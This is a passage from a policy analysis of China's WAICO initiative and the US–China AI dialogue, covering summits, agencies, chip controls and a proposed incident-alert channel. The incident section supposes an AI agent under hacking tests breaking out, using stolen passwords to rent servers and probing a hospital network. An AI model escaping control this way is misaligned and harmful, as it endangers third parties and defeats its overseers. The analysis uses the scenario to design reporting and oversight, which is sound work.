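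China may also have more mundane reasons for not signing. It may not want to add its name to a text that other governments wrote, particularly when the United States hasn't signed, or it may not have received a serious invitation. The American absence makes China's reasons harder to judge, since American companies have at least as much to protect.

In November 2026 the United States and nine other countries signed an AI declaration of their own. When asked about it, China's foreign ministry objected to drawing ideological lines and forming "closed and exclusive small circles", almost the same complaint as in the 2023 initiative. The objection applies much less to the Finnish and Norwegian call, because any leader could join it and the first signatories included both Kenya and Singapore.

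### A rival body or a missing voice

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China calls WAICO a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of mostly rich democracies linked to the OECD. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), summarising the Chinese magazine Caixin, similarly describes a push to shape governance outside the UN system. This is in tension with China's insistence that the UN should be the main channel. China answers that WAICO will support the UN, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. But WAICO is legally separate from the UN, and China initiated and hosts it, which gives Beijing a position it could not have in the General Assembly.

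The first argument for WAICO is that other AI governance initiatives leave out many countries. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven prominent non-UN initiatives and found that 118 countries, most of them developing, belonged to none. Their citizens will use AI systems, and may lose jobs or money because of them, under standards their governments had no part in writing. Costigan thinks China's offer of protection from exclusion probably matters more to these countries, which make up most of the world, than to those with frontier labs.

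Both descriptions can be true. China has an interest in building a rival body, and it can recruit members because the older bodies left so many countries out. Governments can also join WAICO without giving up other memberships. Brazil and Serbia, both founders, already belonged to GPAI. Kazakhstan, at least, wants both the training courses and the inspections. Its government signed the WAICO agreement in July, when President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev spoke after Xi in Shanghai, and Tokayev signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for independent testing in September.

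Schaefer notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance organisations haven't been very successful, though she finds this offer more attractive than most. WAICO has gained nine more members in under four months, which is a reasonable start, but they have not broadened it much politically. The only European founders on the published list are Russia, Belarus and Serbia.

Xinhua says WAICO's members will act on the principles of sovereign equality and consultation. That may give Togo or Laos some say over which courses WAICO runs and which projects it supports. But it gives them no evident say over what Chinese developers release, and American developers are outside the organisation. A government worried about a dangerous model from either country would still have to take its complaint elsewhere.

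## AI talks between China and the United States

China and the United States first held official talks on AI in May 2024. Since then, they have agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They have also set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but have not publicly explained how the channel will work. This is limited progress for two and a half years, but the two governments held no formal AI talks for 28 of those months, so it is little evidence of what steady engagement could achieve.

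### What the meetings produced

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024: officials | Concern about misuse of AI, including by China | Objection to American restrictions | No second round |
| Lima, November 2024: Biden and Xi | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | A political commitment |
| Busan, October 2025: Trump and Xi | Trade, with no AI dialogue | AI named as an area for cooperation | Nothing specific |
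| Beijing, May 2026: Trump and Xi | No matching announcement at first | An AI dialogue | First session four months later |
| New York and Washington, September 2026: trade teams, then Trump and Xi | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident channel | An "AI Dialogue" and an incident channel | Details unpublished |
| Shenzhen, November 2026: Trump and Xi | No major military action without a human involved | AI should always stay under human control | No joint text |

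The White House's senior director for technology and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American side at the Geneva talks. The foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese side, according to *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a study by the Asia Society, a US non-profit. China's readout also listed officials from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the National Development and Reform Commission, and the science and industry ministries.

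Beijing's own readout confirms McGuire's account that the Chinese side complained about American restrictions. McGuire's recollection that only the Americans sent technical experts is harder to confirm. Asia Society says both sides sent generalists who lacked the technical capacity and authority to deal with frontier models. The CAC's presence is weak evidence against McGuire's version, though a list of delegates doesn't show who spoke.

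According to Asia Society, the channel did not survive the change of American administration because its staff were generalists. That can't be the whole explanation, since the two sides had already gone eight months without a second round of talks when the administration changed.

Biden and Xi made the nuclear commitment in Lima on 16 November 2024, and both governments' accounts include it. The commitment has no inspection clause and hardly needs one. Neither leader gains by letting software start a nuclear war, so each has a reason to comply whatever the other does. That also makes it a poor model for agreements that would require either country to give up something it values. McGuire says nuclear weapons are probably "a class of one", because there is no other military capability for which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

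Trump and Xi dealt mainly with trade when they met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. China's readout listed AI as a promising area for cooperation, along with fighting infectious diseases and money laundering. The American list of results included fentanyl, farm goods and rare earths but did not mention AI talks. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed chips.

The Beijing summit of May 2026 revived the dialogue. Asia Society points out that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal outcome, while Washington had issued no parallel statement weeks later. It takes this as a sign that the two governments were not equally ready. The difference may also mean that Beijing wanted the dialogue more, which would fit McGuire's view of which side expects to gain from it.

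### September 2026 and after

The first session took place in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the teams, and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer took part in the trade discussions. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in one sentence at the end and names no AI specialist. China's commerce ministry called the session the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to CCTV's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) ("Commerce Ministry: China and the US Held Their First Dialogue on AI"). The ministry also promised to handle follow-up within that mechanism.

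Lim and Kok (2026) reported the next day, in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that the two sides had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The leaders endorsed the idea during Xi's state visit to Washington later that week.

The two governments then published parallel but slightly different texts, which ChinaTechNews quotes in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) promises the next exchange "by November", and the Chinese text "in November". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text still calls it AI.

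Neither text defines an incident. On 8 October, a reporter asked when the dialogue would meet and who would attend. China's foreign ministry referred the question to "the department in charge", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026) ("When Will the US–China AI Dialogue First Meet?"). The foreign ministry leads China's AI diplomacy but apparently doesn't lead this dialogue. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

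Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plans on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and said the Shenzhen summit would advance it.

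Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for an hour on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced what sounded like a new commitment on military AI, but he described it in two ways. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". Only the second version would let an army's drone choose a tank and attack it without human involvement, since a strike on one tank is hardly a major action.

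China's readout contains neither version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, as he had been doing since July. In late November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. For now, the Shenzhen pledge is much weaker evidence of Chinese intentions than the Lima pledge, which Beijing published itself. Even the narrow version would require little change, because no general wants software to launch a major operation without orders.

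Neither government seems to have announced a separate November session of the dialogue. They may have meant the Shenzhen summit to count as the November session. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Two plans for running the talks

McGuire's plan, written before the Beijing summit, was for the United States to talk about safety alone, expect no agreement yet, and tighten its chip controls at the same time. He listed four gaps to close:

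- China can buy some advanced American chips legally.
- Its companies can rent others through data centres abroad.
- Smugglers bring in more through third countries.
- Chinese factories make chips with American equipment.

McGuire expects China to produce about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. In the spring, he estimated the American lead at eight months and thought tighter controls could extend it to eighteen or twenty-four. At that point, Beijing might fear American AI enough to accept limits on its own AI in exchange for modest limits on the United States.

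The plan has two difficulties. McGuire says that nobody could verify an agreement now, but he expects China to comply later for fear that superior American models would detect cheating. Those claims are consistent only if a longer lead makes verification possible, and he doesn't explain how it would. The plan also requires an American president to accept limits when the country's advantage is greatest. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

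Asia Society argues that in both countries the people who understand frontier models lack authority, while those with authority can't evaluate the models. It says a summit produces "a channel, not a process" unless it includes both groups.

| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Test models | CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, through voluntary agreements with developers; the Energy Department for nuclear risks | CAICT, the Shanghai AI Lab and a few other institutes |
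| Judge threats to security | The National Security Agency and other cyber agencies | The ministries of state security and public security, and the army |
| Give orders to developers | No agency with general authority over releases | The CAC, for services offered to the public |
| Negotiate | The Treasury, with the State Department | Vice-Premier He and the commerce ministry, with the foreign ministry |
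| Reach the leader | Bessent | Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who also oversees the CAC |

CAISI knows more about AI testing than any other part of the US government, but its position is weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. An executive order that month invited developers to voluntarily give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release, mainly to test their hacking ability. Asia Society hopes the dialogue will force Beijing to give a smaller group of CnAISDA's members real authority over testing.

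Asia Society wrote that each government's choice of department to run the dialogue would show how it saw the problem. Both chose their trade negotiators, who are senior and already meet regularly but have little technical knowledge. McGuire and Sheehan both want to keep chips out of the talks, which is harder when the officials running them mainly bargain over tariffs.

### What rivals can share

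A test for dangerous AI capabilities can itself be dangerous. If American and Chinese scientists wrote a shared exam on making a virus more contagious, the questions would reveal which steps are difficult, and the answers would be even more dangerous. A model's results would also reveal its capabilities to the other government.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) judges topics by whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It finds that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. A verification method might let one country check how much computing power another country's training run used without seeing the model.

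Asia Society thinks biological, chemical and nuclear misuse may be the easiest topic to start with, since neither government wants third parties to gain such knowledge. It considers hacking much more sensitive, because of Chinese cyber operations against American infrastructure and American concern that China steals technology.

There is a precedent for sharing safeguards while keeping the underlying knowledge secret. Since April 2024 the US Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret setting. It also helped the company build a filter that recognises dangerous nuclear questions, and other developers are learning how the filter was built. American and Chinese biologists could similarly agree on what a good test should measure, such as whether a novice using an AI model completes more laboratory steps than a novice using a search engine. Each country would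 then write its own questions and keep them secret.

The United States could partly check China's compliance with an agreement on open-weight models. If China promised that no open release would exceed an agreed threshold, American testers could download each new model and test it themselves. McGuire's claim that any agreement would be impossible to verify is therefore too strong for the models China publishes, though it holds much better for models that a developer uses only internally. China would have more trouble checking leading American models, because it can't download their weights. Chinese researchers have argued that a proper safety assessment requires access to the system, and Asia Society notes that Washington can easily take this as a request for American technology.

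### How an incident channel could work

An alert reveals less than a test does, and both governments have already agreed to the idea of alerts. The most specific Chinese proposal comes from Yuyuan Tantian, the state-linked account that also explained the draft export controls. Its October article, which Wallstreetcn reproduced as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US–China AI Dialogue Will Discuss"), cited people close to the Chinese negotiators. They wanted to settle what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what to do if a government fails to report.

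If a Chinese developer were testing an agent's hacking skills, as OpenAI was in July 2026, the agent could break out, use stolen passwords to rent servers in Virginia, and start probing a hospital's network. American defenders who traced the attack to a Chinese company might well take it for a state operation and retaliate. This is roughly the misunderstanding Bessent has in mind.

The two governments would first need to agree on what triggers an alert. A threshold of "any loss of control" would require one whenever an agent deleted the wrong files. A threshold of "a threat to national security" would produce alerts too late, because the developer wouldn't know whether an affected hospital mattered to the Pentagon. A better rule would require an alert whenever an AI system acts without permission on somebody else's computers and the developer can't confirm that it has stopped.

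The first message would have to go out within hours, even with most of the facts missing. Ordinary reporting is much slower. For example, California's AI law gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

| Information | Would China disclose it? | Could the United States check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The addresses and accounts the agent is using | Yes, at once | Yes, in American network records |
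| What the developer had told the agent to do | In outline | Partly, from the agent's behaviour |
| Whether the agent has stopped | Yes | Only on networks Americans can see |
| How it got past the safeguards | Probably not | No |
| The model's weights and full test results | No | No |

The United States would disclose the same things if an American agent reached a Chinese network. Neither side would have to share anything that helped the other build a better model, although an alert would reveal that a developer has an agent capable of breaking out.

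A government could abuse the channel by describing a deliberate attack as an accident. But if it wanted the attack to continue, it would be reluctant to send the addresses and accounts, because Americans could use them to shut the agent out. It could still reveal a few servers and keep others secret, so the alert would be good evidence of an accident but not proof.

The absence of an alert is much harder to verify than an alert. If an agent escaped inside China and never reached a foreign network, outsiders would probably learn of it only through a leak. So neither government should take a lack of alerts as a sign that nothing has gone wrong. The channel would still be useful even if some incidents went unreported, because the alerts that matter most to the government receiving them are about its own networks.

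#### Who in China could deliver it

He Lifeng could agree to these terms but could not carry them out. Asia Society finds that neither the commerce ministry nor the foreign ministry has the authority to direct China's security and technology agencies.

The CAC is the best candidate. Developers already answer to it, and it works with CNCERT, whose engineers could read an alert and act on it. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident. It is unclear whether an escaped agent counts as one, so the CAC would need to state that it does. If the developer couldn't stop the agent, the Ministry of Public Security could order the shutdown of servers inside China. Cai Qi could take the matter to Xi.

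The security ministries might object to telling Americans about a weakness in a Chinese system. Only the top leadership could overrule them, which is a good reason for Xi to approve the list of reportable incidents in advance.

The United States would need a similar arrangement, because the Treasury's small staff could hardly run an emergency desk. Perhaps the federal cybersecurity agency could receive alerts and CAISI could interpret them.

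A hotline between the two governments would also need someone to answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Technical staff might be more willing to respond than ministers, particularly if they exchanged test messages every month. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, also want the two governments to talk regularly before they need to.

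### Do talks buy China time or chips?

China gains time from talks only if the United States holds back measures it would otherwise take. There is little sign of this so far. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, including on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Xi still met Trump and asked for cooperation on AI risks. The talks also cannot be the reason Chinese models have come closer to the frontier, since most of that progress happened while there were no talks.

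China has won some relief from export controls through trade bargaining, which evidently gives it more leverage than safety talks do. After the Busan meeting, the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended new controls on rare earths. Washington agreed to license Nvidia's H200 chip in December 2025, five months before the two countries agreed to an AI dialogue at the Beijing summit.

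The objection could become stronger. The officials who negotiated the trade truce now also run the AI dialogue. Michelle Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the truce expires on 10 January 2027. If He Lifeng offered a better incident channel in return for chips during the next round of bargaining, McGuire's warning would look correct.

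The usual reply is that countries can work together on shared risks without trusting each other. Sheehan makes this argument about safety work in general, and it is clearly right about alerts. A government that reports an escaped AI agent lowers its own risk of retaliation, so it has a reason to report even if it expects the other side to stay silent. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who say talks would also teach Washington about China's progress and weak points, though Chinese officials would learn about the United States too.

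The reply is much weaker when applied to limits on what developers may build. If both countries promised not to train agents above a certain level of hacking ability, each would gain by secretly breaking the promise while the other kept it. Such an agreement needs verification, which neither government has publicly offered.

The dialogue can reasonably begin with alerts and testing methods while American chip controls stay in place. In a November column for the Chinese magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("US–China AI Dialogue: What to Discuss Next"), Gilad Abiri proposes that the two sides then discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices is close to this. Turning those practices into obligations would be difficult, because a government that accepted them might have to delay one of its own best models.
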